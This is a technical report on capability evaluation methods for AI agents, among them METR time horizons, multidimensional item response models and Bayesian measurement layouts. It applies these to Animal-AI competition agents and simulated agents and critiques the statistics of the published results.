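where *tⱼ* is the human time for the task, *hᵢ* the agent's horizon and β*ᵢ* the steepness of its curve. The logarithm of the horizon is the ability, the logarithm of human time is the demand, and the bracket is the margin. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and an invented steepness of 0.6 per doubling, it succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

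This avoids one weakness of population-based models. The demands don't depend on other AI systems, so adding a twelfth agent to the table leaves the horizons of the first eleven unchanged. People also understand the unit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most task times come from contractors with about five years of relevant experience, who receive the same instructions as the agents. METR averages only their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable completion times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

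Human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been close to 50% on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. De Boeck and Wilson's error term is therefore large here, and more runs of the same tasks would narrow the estimate much less than new tasks would.

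Multiplying human time by the same factor may not raise difficulty by the same amount either. Ge and colleagues cite a finding that estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this relationship was linear. The curve was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The refitted horizons also predicted held-out results better, which is a good reason to prefer the nonlinear curve.

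The longest tasks in METR's suite limit how long a time horizon it can measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was still too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely when it came out the next month. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so little in the suite could bound its ability from above. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

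Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours and an agent passes 80% of them. The agent's time horizon is then longer than 16 hours, and its value depends on how steeply success would fall on longer tasks that nobody has built.

| Assumed steepness per doubling of human time | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 hours |
| 0.6 | 79 hours |
| 0.4 | 177 hours |

The evaluator can estimate the curve's steepness from shorter tasks but has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond 16 hours. Fithian's flat stretch shows that it might not. An agent that passed everything would have no finite maximum-likelihood horizon, as with a perfect record under the Rasch model. Whichever model the evaluator chooses, locating an ability requires tasks demanding enough for the subject to fail some of them.

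METR has since added tasks to its suite. It published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. An agent may thus handle long programming tasks and still fail at work that calls for judgement, and a single time horizon cannot represent both facts.

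### Several abilities and the items that need them

Fischer's model has the same limitation, because a ramp adds 1.5 to the difficulty for every agent. It therefore cannot describe both agent A from the first section, which fails on ramps, and agent B, which fails on hidden rewards.

*Multidimensional* item response models give each subject several abilities. In the form that Mark Reckase treats at length in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (2009), each item has a slope for each ability:

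$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\theta_{ik} - d_j\Big).$$

Here θ*ᵢₖ* is subject *i*'s ability of kind *k*, the slope *aⱼₖ* is how strongly item *j* draws on that ability, and *dⱼ* is the item's overall difficulty. A task with a ramp and a visible reward would have a high slope for navigation and a slope of zero for object permanence, so B would beat A. If the reward were hidden and the ground flat, the slope would be high for object permanence and zero for navigation, so A would beat B.

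When the slopes are estimated from scores alone, the scores do not determine what the abilities are. An analyst could replace navigation and object permanence with their sum and their difference, adjust the slopes to match, and get the same prediction for every agent on every item. To give the abilities a definite meaning, the analyst has to specify beforehand which items need which ability. Psychometricians record this in a *Q-matrix*, a table of ones and zeros that Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced in the 1980s to diagnose pupils' mistakes. Here is one for the arena.

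| Item | Object permanence | Memory | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in view, up a ramp | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lights go out, reward stays where it was | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward behind one of three walls, flat ground | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward behind one of three walls, ramps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the slope at zero wherever the table has a 0 ties each ability to particular items. The choice of items also matters, because without the second row the columns for object permanence and memory would be identical, and no amount of data could separate the two abilities. The *qⱼₖ* in Fischer's equation form a similar table, but there a feature makes the item harder for everyone, while a 1 in the Q-matrix means that the subject's own level of that ability affects the chance of success.

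*Cognitive diagnosis models* simplify the abilities instead. They treat each one as a skill that the subject either has or lacks, which suits a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can borrow when subtracting. The best-known is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Let α*ᵢₖ* be 1 if subject *i* has skill *k* and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}$$

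is 1 if the subject has every skill that the item requires, and 0 if even one is missing. (This η has nothing to do with Fischer's weights.) A subject with all the required skills succeeds with probability 1 − *sⱼ*, where *sⱼ* is the chance of a slip. Any other subject succeeds only by luck, with probability *gⱼ*.

The first section's calculation about the agent that failed to fetch its reward used a small DINA model, with slip and guessing rates of 10% and exactly one of three skills missing. If any combination of skills could be missing, there would be eight possible profiles, or 1,024 with ten skills. The calculation also shows how much the results depend on the Q-matrix. If the analyst forgets to record that an item needs memory, agents with poor memory will fail it, and the model will either treat those failures as slips or attribute them to the lack of a skill the agents have.

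Describing most agents' abilities as present or absent is crude, because many agents can navigate for 5 metres but not for 50. DINA also treats an agent that lacks one required skill the same as an agent that lacks all of them.

### Can a surplus of one ability make up for a lack of another?

With graded abilities, the analyst has to decide how they combine. Take an agent with a memory of 3 and a navigation ability of 0, and an item that demands 1 of each. The margins are 2 and −1. Adding them gives

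$$\sigma\big((3-1)+(0-1)\big) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73.$$

This is a *compensatory* rule, since the surplus of memory makes up for the lack of navigation. The alternative is to turn each margin into a probability and multiply:

$$\sigma(3-1)\times\sigma(0-1) \approx 0.88 \times 0.27 \approx 0.24.$$

The product is *non-compensatory*. Even with perfect memory, the agent could not exceed 27%, because it still has to reach the reward. DINA is an extreme version of this rule.

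For the arena, the product seems right, because remembering the correct wall does not help an agent get up a ramp. For other tasks, the sum is more plausible. An agent that knows a software library well may not need to reason much about an error message, while an agent that reasons well may work out what the library does. Abilities tend to compensate for each other when a task can be solved in several ways, but usually not when it has several necessary steps.

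A single success rate cannot distinguish the two rules. If the agent succeeded 24% of the time, an analyst could make the sum give 24% too by raising the item's difficulty. The rules differ in how they predict success will change when one ability changes and the other stays fixed. The table shows the effect of raising memory from 1 to 3, with both demands still at 1.

| Navigation | Rule | Success with memory 1 | Success with memory 3 | Odds multiplied by |
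|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 0.27 | 0.73 | 7.4 |
| 0 | Product | 0.13 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Sum | 0.88 | 0.98 | 7.4 |
| 3 | Product | 0.44 | 0.78 | 4.4 |

Under the sum, a given improvement in memory multiplies the odds of success by the same factor however well the agent navigates, whereas under the product it helps much less when navigation is weak. To tell the rules apart, an evaluator needs agents with uneven profiles, items that demand both abilities at once, and items that measure each ability alone. If every agent is good at everything or bad at everything, both rules will fit the data about equally well. The evaluator can also compensate for a missing ability experimentally, for example by telling a forgetful agent which wall to go to in a written note. If the agent's success rate on the ramp items barely changes, that is evidence against the sum.

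### One planning ability or two?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these models on language models' planning, using ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of formal planning problems such as moving packages by truck and aeroplane. The benchmark has eight kinds of task with 130 items each. In one, the language model lists every action that is currently possible. In another, it finds the first invalid step in a plan. Others require it to consider all possible situations, for instance to decide whether some action could ever become possible.

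The comparison treats nine open-weight language models under three conditions as 27 respondents. The language models either answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked inside an agent scaffold with files for keeping track of their search. Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models with one to four abilities, combined by a sum or a product. Each item's difficulty was the sum of an effect for its kind of task and an item-specific residual, as in an explanatory model with an error term.

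They held out a fifth of the responses at a time and scored the predictions by the average negative log probability of the actual outcome, where lower is better. They also calculated AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for each parameter.

| Abilities | Rule | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Sum | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
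| 2 | Product | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Product | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Product | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

The model with two abilities under the product rule has the lowest AIC and BIC, and adding a third and fourth ability improves the predictions only slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that planning draws on two abilities, and that strength in one cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

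The table gives little support to the second half of that conclusion. In their additive model every slope is fixed at 1, so the two abilities enter only as θ₁ + θ₂. A single ability equal to that sum would give the same predictions, so the model labelled "2, sum" is another version of the one-ability model. The small difference in error probably comes from the priors. Properly testing compensation would require slopes that vary between items, as in Reckase's form. The researchers also did not fit a single ability with varying discrimination, so part of the product rule's advantage could come from its flexibility.

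The BIC figures are also fragile, because they depend on how observations are counted. BIC's penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the number of observations, and the gap between the published AIC and BIC values implies that 9 observations were counted. With all 27 respondents counted, BIC would favour the one-ability model by more than 1,100 points. The held-out predictions are better evidence, and they favour two abilities over one, although the gain in accuracy is only 1.4 percentage points.

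How the two abilities vary across models is more persuasive. What Huang and colleagues call *operational reasoning*, which covers what an action does and whether it is possible now, rises with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. *Structural enumeration*, which is working out which situations can be reached at all, stays nearly flat. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, the coefficient was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Some of that flatness may be a floor effect, because nearly every model fails the hardest structural items, and an ability is hard to estimate when it lies below the easiest useful item or above the hardest.

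The researchers also tried supplying a missing ability by giving one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a verified list of everything reachable in each problem, without the answer. On questions about reachable facts, its accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. A partial list lowered it to 37%, and padding of the same length made no difference. When the researchers added these results to the fitted model, the estimate for structural enumeration rose, while the estimate for operational reasoning did not clearly change. A second AI model, Gemma-4-12B, showed the same pattern. However, the complete list hardly helped Qwen on the other two structural tasks, where accuracy went from 54% to 52% and from 7% to 10%. The selective effect suggests that the two abilities are separable, but most of it comes from questions about reachable facts.

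The names of the abilities are less well supported than their number. Listing every action that is currently possible counts as an operational task, yet its structural difficulty is higher than that of two of the three structural tasks. The second ability may have as much to do with finding answers unaided as with exploring a space of situations. Before fitting the model, Huang and colleagues tagged the tasks with features such as "requires search", which has a correlation of 0.50 with structural difficulty. But all 130 items of each kind share the same tags, so the correlation rests on eight kinds of task, not 1,040 separate items. Of the properties they calculated for each individual problem, plan length was most strongly related to structural difficulty, and problems with longer plans were easier. By contrast, researchers using a measurement layout record each item's demands, state which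 ability has to meet each demand, and choose the linking functions that combine the margins, all before they estimate any ability.

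## What is a measurement layout, and how are abilities inferred with one?

A measurement layout is a directed graph that connects an item's demand tags and an agent's abilities to the agent's score on that item. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it affects. For instance, the distance to a reward and the agent's navigation skill both have arrows to the probability that the agent reaches the reward. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which applies layouts to populations of interacting agents, describes layouts as hierarchical Bayesian networks, in which each node's probability distribution depends only on the nodes with arrows into it.

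The analyst draws the graph, writes a formula for every node with incoming arrows, and then uses the layout in two directions. *Backward inference* estimates the agent's abilities from the tags and the observed scores. *Forward inference* uses those abilities and the tags of a new item to calculate the probability that the agent will pass it.

### What the graph contains

The demand tags are the nodes with known values. The *cognitive profile* consists of the unobservable nodes, which are the agent's abilities, biases and noise level. Each ability is compared with a demand, so more of it never makes success less likely. A bias, such as a pull to the right, has no corresponding demand and helps on some items while hurting on others. The noise level, which Burden and colleagues class under robustness, is the weight, from 0 to 1, on a constant probability of success that doesn't depend on the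 item's tags. An agent with a noise level of 1 would have the same chance of success on every item, however far away the reward was.

The remaining nodes represent performance. The last one is the result, a pass or a fail. The intermediate nodes before it hold values that the evaluator never observes either, such as the probability that the agent could reach the reward if it could see it. These nodes let the analyst state, one step at a time, how the abilities work together.

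A missing arrow is also an assumption. If no arrow runs from wall colour to any other node, the assumption is that colour makes no difference to the agent.

### Linking functions

The formulas at the nodes are called *linking functions*. For a graded demand, the usual choice is σ(ability − demand), which is suitable only if more of the feature always makes the item harder. *Not a Number*, an earlier paper on evaluating agents from the features of their tasks, recommends features that relate to success in one direction only. The reward's side does not meet this condition, since some agents do better when it is on the left and others when it is on the right, so a layout includes it through a bias.

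Some features are either present or absent. For these, Burden and colleagues use

$$1 - (1-a)\,b,$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and *a* is the agent's ability to deal with it, between 0 and 1. An agent with a lava ability of 0.7 gets past lava 70% of the time, and on an item with no lava the formula gives 1, so the ability has no effect.

The analyst then has to combine the intermediate results, and one layout can use both the compensatory and the non-compensatory rule. A third rule is to take the minimum, so that the result depends only on the weakest ability. But the slope of the minimum jumps where a different ability becomes the weakest, and the software that estimates the profile relies on slopes. Burden and colleagues therefore replace minimums and maximums with generalised means, which are smooth approximations. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the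 minimum is 0.30, a generalised mean with an exponent of −10 is 0.32, and the product is 0.27.

### Triangulation with numbers

Suppose an agent has object permanence with probability 1/2 and, independently, can navigate with probability 1/2. It could have both skills, one or neither, whereas in the first section's example we assumed that it lacked exactly one. The agent passes an item with probability 0.9 if it has every skill the item needs, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

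The agent first fails an item that needs both skills, then passes one that needs only navigation. The table shows Bayes' rule applied after each result.

| Profile | Before any results | After the failure | After the pass as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Navigation only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Object permanence only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
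| **Object permanence missing** | **0.50** | **0.64** | **0.83** |
| **Navigation missing** | **0.50** | **0.64** | **0.17** |

The failure raises the probability that each skill is missing by the same amount. The pass then makes it much less likely that navigation is missing. It also raises the probability that object permanence is missing from 0.64 to 0.83, even though the item did not test object permanence, because poor navigation is now an unlikely explanation for the earlier failure. Without that failure, the pass would have left the probability that object permanence is missing at 0.50.

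Forward inference uses the last column. On a new item that needs only object permanence, the agent has the skill with probability 0.17 and lacks it with probability 0.83, so its chance of success is

$$0.17\times0.9 + 0.83\times0.1 \approx 0.23.$$

On another item that needs only navigation, the same calculation gives 0.77.

Repeating the first item would not have shown which skills the agent lacks. After ten failures on items that need both skills, the evaluator can be almost certain that the agent lacks at least one, but the probability that it lacks any particular one is still only 0.67. More failures would not raise that probability, because they are equally likely under all three profiles with a missing skill. The evaluator needs a different kind of item to distinguish these profiles.

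### Why the results of one agent can be enough

The Rasch model cannot estimate anything useful from a single agent. With 69 items it has 69 unknown difficulties and one unknown ability, and any ability will fit the results if the difficulties shift with it. A layout takes the demands from the tags instead of estimating them, so the example below has four unknowns for each agent and 69 results to estimate them from. Burden and colleagues define the layout once and fit it to each agent separately, so adding or removing other agents does not change an agent's profile.

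However, the demands on different abilities have to vary separately across the items, just as a Q-matrix needs columns that differ. To separate eyesight from navigation, the test needs some large distant rewards and some small near ones. It also needs more items as the number of unknowns grows. For complicated layouts, Burden and colleagues recommend estimating each ability on a subset of simpler items before using items that combine several abilities.

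An older way to get a profile is to divide the test into categories and average the scores in each. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) did this with 300 test configurations in categories that cover ten cognitive skills, including avoidance, spatial reasoning and numerosity (handling quantities). But the items in a category need more than one skill, so an agent that cannot get around obstacles may score badly on numerosity because it never reaches the larger reward. A measurement layout can estimate several abilities from the same items.

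With a measurement layout, the analyst has to supply information that item response theory gets from a population of agents. If a linking function misdescribes how a skill works, the estimated ability will be wrong. Burden and colleagues say the biggest challenges in building layouts are the need for detailed knowledge of the domain and for well-designed tests.

### How the computer finds the profile

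With two skills that are either present or absent, one can list all four profiles and calculate the probability of each. That soon becomes impossible with graded abilities. Four unknowns with a hundred possible values each make 100 million profiles, and nine make a billion billion. Burden and colleagues instead use PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian models, to draw a sample of profiles in which the share from each region of values roughly matches that region's posterior probability. They draw the sample with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), an algorithm that Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman published in 2014.

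1. Start with some profile, for example a navigation ability of 1, a visual ability of 1, no bias and a noise level of 0.5. Multiply its prior probability by the probability of all the agent's results under that profile. The product is proportional to the posterior, and the unknown constant *p*(*x*) in Bayes' rule cancels when the algorithm compares two profiles.
2. Calculate how the logarithm of this product would change if each of the four numbers rose slightly. These slopes show the direction in which more probable profiles lie.
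3. Give the profile a push in a random direction and move it in small steps, letting the slopes bend its path. The profile moves like a puck sliding without friction over a bowl whose lowest point is the most probable profile. Momentum also carries the puck up the sides, so the path includes less probable profiles.
4. Extend the path forwards or backwards, doubling its length each time, until its two ends begin to approach each other. Going further would mostly revisit the same ground, so the algorithm stops at this U-turn.
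5. Pick one profile from the path at random, with chances that keep the sample true to the posterior. Record it, then repeat from there with a new push.

Burden and colleagues run two of these chains. They discard the first 1,000 draws, which the algorithm uses to find a good step size, and estimate the posterior from a further 1,000. If 700 of those 1,000 profiles had a navigation ability above 2, the probability that the agent's ability is above 2 would be about 70%. The mean of the draws is the estimate, and their standard deviation is its error bar. To predict performance on a new item, one calculates the chance of success under each recorded profile and averages the results.

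Comparing the two chains can reveal that the sampler got stuck, because chains that have explored the whole posterior should agree. The comparison can't reveal that the layout is wrong, because both chains explore the same posterior either way.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

Burden and colleagues first tried the method on entries to a NeurIPS 2019 competition. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues say the tasks were inspired by research on animal cognition and meant to test nonverbal common sense. Contestants received an example arena with all the objects that might appear in the tests, but not the tests themselves. They could build their agents however they liked.

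The analysis covers 68 of these agents and 69 items that simple goal-directed behaviour can solve. The figures and formulas below come from the 2023 version of the paper, which Burden and colleagues revised in October 2025.

| Node | Values | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the reward, *d* | 0 to 5.3 | known |
| Smallness of the reward, *z* | 0 (largest) to 1.9 (smallest) | known |
| Reward behind, *r* | 0 in front, 0.5 to the side, 1 behind | known |
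| Side of the reward, *s* | −1 left, 0 centre, 1 right | known |
| Navigation ability, *N* | 0 to 5.3 | uniform |
| Visual ability, *V* | 0 to 1.9 | uniform |
| Right bias, *B* | any number | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Noise level, *n* | 0 to 1 | uniform |

Each ability has the same range as the demand it has to meet. Three linking functions connect the nodes to the result:

$$P_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\big(N - d(1+\tfrac{1}{2}r) + B s\big)$$

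$$P_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(V - z)$$

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-n)\,P_{\text{nav}}\,P_{\text{vis}} + n\,\nu$$

A reward behind the agent counts as one and a half times as far away. The bias is in units of distance, so a right bias of 1 makes a reward on the right one unit easier to reach and a reward on the left one unit harder. A right bias can therefore make up for weak navigation when the reward is on the right, but not for weak eyesight, because the layout multiplies the two probabilities.

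The constant ν is 1 minus the agent's average success rate. For an agent that passes 90% of items, noise therefore pulls the predictions towards 10%, when one would expect it to pull them towards 90%. As a result, a high noise level fits badly for any agent that nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The published estimates follow this pattern, with noise levels around 0.02 at the top and bottom of the ranking and as high as 0.48 in the middle. So the noise level depends partly on the agent's success rate and is not a pure measure of how erratic the agent is.

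The visual term depends only on the size of the reward, although distant objects also look smaller. An agent with bad eyesight might fail on large rewards because they are far away, and the layout would attribute those failures to poor navigation ability. An arrow from distance to visual performance would allow for this, but distance would then affect both visual and navigation performance, making the two abilities harder to separate.

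### A prediction for one agent

An agent called Juohmaru passed 54% of the items. Its estimates are 2.50 for navigation, 0.92 for vision and 0.26 for noise, and ν is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. An invented item has a reward at a distance of 2, a smallness of 0.5 and a position neither left nor right, so the bias has no effect.

| Step | Reward in front | Reward behind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after the adjustment | 2 | 3 |
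| Navigation margin | 2.50 − 2 = 0.50 | 2.50 − 3 = −0.50 |
| *P*(nav) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| *P*(vis) = σ(0.92 − 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Prediction after noise | 0.74 × 0.38 + 0.26 × 0.46 ≈ 0.40 | 0.74 × 0.23 + 0.26 × 0.46 ≈ 0.29 |

Turning the agent away from the reward lowers its predicted chance of success by 11 percentage points. This calculation treats the estimates as exact, but the navigation estimate has a standard deviation of 1.08. Moving navigation from one standard deviation below the estimate to one above it raises the predicted chance of success with the reward in front from 0.28 to 0.49. Uncertainty about the ability therefore affects the prediction more than the reward's position does. But this layout predicts that the agent will do worse with the reward behind it, whatever its ability.

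### What the profiles show

The table gives the estimates for six agents, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The first row shows what the priors alone imply, before the model is fitted to any results.

| Agent | Items passed | Navigation | Vision | Right bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prior* | – | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0 ± 1 |
| ironbar | 99% | 4.88 ± 0.34 | 1.84 ± 0.08 | −0.16 ± 0.84 |
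| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.14 ± 0.85 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.08 ± 0.98 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 | 0.40 ± 0.95 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 | 0.58 ± 0.69 |
| Thursday | 30% | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 1.14 ± 0.76 |

The agents ocorcoll-AI and cocel pass almost the same share of items, but the layout attributes cocel's failures to navigation and most of ocorcoll-AI's to vision. Their developers would therefore have different things to fix.

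Some of these estimates are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The estimate of cocel's visual ability, 1.07 ± 0.51, is almost the same as the prior. Cocel navigates badly, and under the product rule, an agent that seldom reaches anything gives little evidence about how well it sees. Juohmaru's estimates are also close to the middle of the prior ranges, and 69 results reduced the standard deviation of its navigation estimate only from 1.53 to 1.08.

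The evidence for the biases is weaker still. Burden and colleagues single out two agents as strongly biased, Thursday at 1.14 and Koozyt_Hiperdyne at −0.78. The second estimate has a standard deviation of 0.98, so it is compatible with no bias or even a bias in the opposite direction. Burden and colleagues also use bias to explain why Thursday passes only 30% of the items, about the same as the agent MadStorks (28%), even though Thursday's estimated navigation ability is higher. But the navigation estimates, 0.71 ± 0.50 for Thursday and 0.39 ± 0.33 for MadStorks, overlap so much that the two agents may be equally good navigators. If they are, bias isn't needed to explain their similar pass rates.

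Another check is to compare each profile with the agent's raw results. *Not a Number* introduced the agent characteristic grid for this purpose, a plot with one feature on each axis and each cell coloured by success rate. Juohmaru's failures are concentrated where the reward is small and far away, so its results follow the demands well. An agent called sparklemotion passed 36% of the items, but its results do not follow the demands well, and the layout gives it low abilities and a noise level of 0.31.

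The grid can also show a pattern that the profile misses. An agent called y.yang passed 70% of the items, and its failures form a diagonal band across the grid of size and distance. Failures that line up like this probably have a common cause, but the layout infers fairly high abilities and attributes the band to a little noise. A developer who looked only at the profile would not suspect a systematic weakness.

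The error bars may also be too narrow. The identifiers of the 69 items form 23 groups of three. If each group contains variants of one arena, an agent that misreads the arena is likely to fail all three, which violates the local independence that the likelihood assumes.

### Predictions for held-out items

Holding out a fifth of the 69 items leaves only about 14 for testing, so Burden and colleagues repeated the test 15 times with different random splits and averaged each agent's Brier scores. The layout predicted better than the agent's average success rate did for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the items, which were 33 of the 68. Eleven of those 33 passed 26% of the items and have nearly identical profiles, so they may be repeated tests of much the same behaviour.

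Burden and colleagues point out that these are the agents whose results have variation to explain. Predicting every item from an agent's average success rate gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 if the agent passes half of the items and only about 0.01 if it passes 99%, so there is little room to improve on the average for the best agents. But the printed formulas suggest that the layout has a further problem with these agents.

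The following calculation uses only those formulas and is not in the paper. Visual ability cannot exceed 1.9, and the largest reward has a smallness of 0. The highest possible value of the visual term is therefore

$$\sigma(1.9 - 0) \approx 0.87.$$

The layout multiplies this by the navigation term, which is at most 1, so it cannot give any agent more than an 87% chance of success on any item. Noise cannot raise the prediction for a good agent, because its ν is close to 0. But 15 of the 68 agents passed at least 90% of the items, and ironbar and the winner of the competition passed 99%. An agent with an 87% chance on each of 69 items would pass 68 or more less than once in a thousand attempts. If the layout predicted 0.87 on every item for an agent that passes 99%, the Brier score would be about 0.024, more than twice that of the plain average.

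The simplest explanation would be that the code includes a slope that the printed table omits, making the visual term σ(*k*(*V* − *z*)) for some *k* above 1. A slope of about 2.4 would raise the ceiling on the largest rewards to 99%. It would not help with the smallest rewards, where the best possible margin is 1.9 − 1.9 = 0 and the visual term is 0.5 for any slope. It also would not help when the most distant reward lies behind the agent, because that reward counts as 7.95 units away and navigation ability can't exceed 5.3. To describe agents that pass nearly everything, the layout would need both steeper curves and abilities that can rise well above the hardest demand in the test.

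## Does a measurement layout recover abilities that are known in advance?

The Olympics study could not show whether its profiles were right, because nobody knows the true navigation ability of an agent such as Juohmaru. Burden and colleagues therefore turned to 30 simulated agents whose strengths and weaknesses they had set themselves, three of which appeared in the first section. Each simulated agent was a rule that gave a probability of success for every item, such as 95% without lava and 10% with it. A computer drew passes and failures at those rates instead of running the agent in an arena.

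The researchers split into two teams. Team A wrote the rules and generated the results. Team B saw the results but not the rules, built a measurement layout and used the inferred profiles to describe each agent. The separation was incomplete because both teams knew the test battery and the abilities it was meant to involve.

### The items and the agents

The items came from O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object-permanence tasks set in the Animal-AI arena and modelled on experiments with primates and chicks.

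| Kind of task | What happens | Items that need object permanence | Control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | The reward drops behind one of three walls. The agent picks a ramp and cannot come back to try another. | 359 | 239 |
| Grid | The reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. | 191 | 239 |
| Chick | The reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward ends up behind a screen. | 36 | 1,195 |
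| Basic | The agent fetches a reward, sometimes past lava or up a ramp. | – | 521 |

An agent can solve the control items without object permanence. In the cup controls, for example, the walls are transparent or missing, and in the grid controls the holes are too shallow to hide the reward. An agent that fails these as well may just be bad at climbing ramps. Burden and colleagues report 2,188 unique items, but their separate counts add up to 2,780, perhaps because some control items belong to more than one kind of task.

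Team A's agents were of four types.

| Type | Agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes every item with a probability of 0.9 |
| Achilles heel | 11 | Has object permanence but passes only 10% of items with a ramp |
| Context-specific | 12 | Solves the basic and cup tasks and fails the others |
| Fraudster | 2 | Lacks object permanence and goes to where it last saw the reward |

### Seven abilities

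Team B's layout has seven abilities: vision, navigation on flat ground, memory, object permanence, and the ability to deal with lava, platforms and ramps. It also has a side bias and a noise level. The abilities are non-compensatory, so the layout multiplies the probabilities for navigation, vision and object permanence.

Object permanence depends on memory in this layout. An agent may understand that a hidden reward still exists and yet forget where it went. If *M* is the agent's memory ability in seconds, *t* the time the reward is out of sight, *O* the agent's object-permanence ability and *D* the item's demand on it, then

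$$P_{\text{OP}} = \sigma(M-t)\;\sigma(O-D).$$

If an agent has a memory ability of 2.7 and the reward is hidden for 4 seconds, the first factor is σ(−1.3) ≈ 0.21. The agent's probability of success on the item cannot exceed 0.21, however good its object permanence.

The paper gives two versions of the demand *D*. In the main text, it is the number of hiding places times the time under occlusion. In the appendix, it is the number of hiding places times 4 seconds, the longest time in the battery. This reading of the appendix follows the explanation beside the formula in its table, because the formula has unbalanced brackets and, taken literally, would make more able agents less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent with an ability of 10 faces three hiding places and a one-second wait. The main text's demand is 3, which gives σ(7) ≈ 1.00, whereas the appendix's is 12, which gives σ(−2) ≈ 0.12.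 It is unclear from the paper which version produced the results. The table also caps object permanence at 48.4, although several agents have estimates of 50, so the table cannot match the code exactly.

### How close the estimates came

The layout estimated abilities well for agents with one clear weakness. Agent 6 passed 95% of items without lava and 10% of items with it, and its estimated lava ability was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent 9, which the first section described as struggling with ramps, had an estimated ramp ability of 0.14. Agent 11 had poor eyesight, and its success rate rose with the size of the reward, reaching 50% at a size of 1.5. That size corresponds to a visual ability of 3.5 in the layout's units, and the layout estimated 3.6.

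Burden and colleagues compared Team B's descriptions with Team A's rules and judged that the layout had led to a correct description for around 75% of the agents. Team B identified all the reference agents, most of the Achilles heel agents and neither fraudster, and partly recovered the context-specific agents. Since 75% of 30 agents is 22 or 23, at least six of the 12 context-specific agents must have been counted as correct, so the figure depends on how partial matches are treated. It also depends on human judgement, because Team B had to interpret the numbers. For instance, Team B saw that Agent 2 had middling abilities, wide error bars and a 50% success rate, and correctly concluded that it passed items at random.

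To check the estimates numerically, the researchers rescaled every ability to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between the estimate and the true value. They did this for all 30 agents and for the 13 that Team A had built using only features in the layout. The last column, calculated for this report from the other two, gives the implied error for the remaining 17.

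| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents with modelled features only | Other 17 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | below 0.1 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

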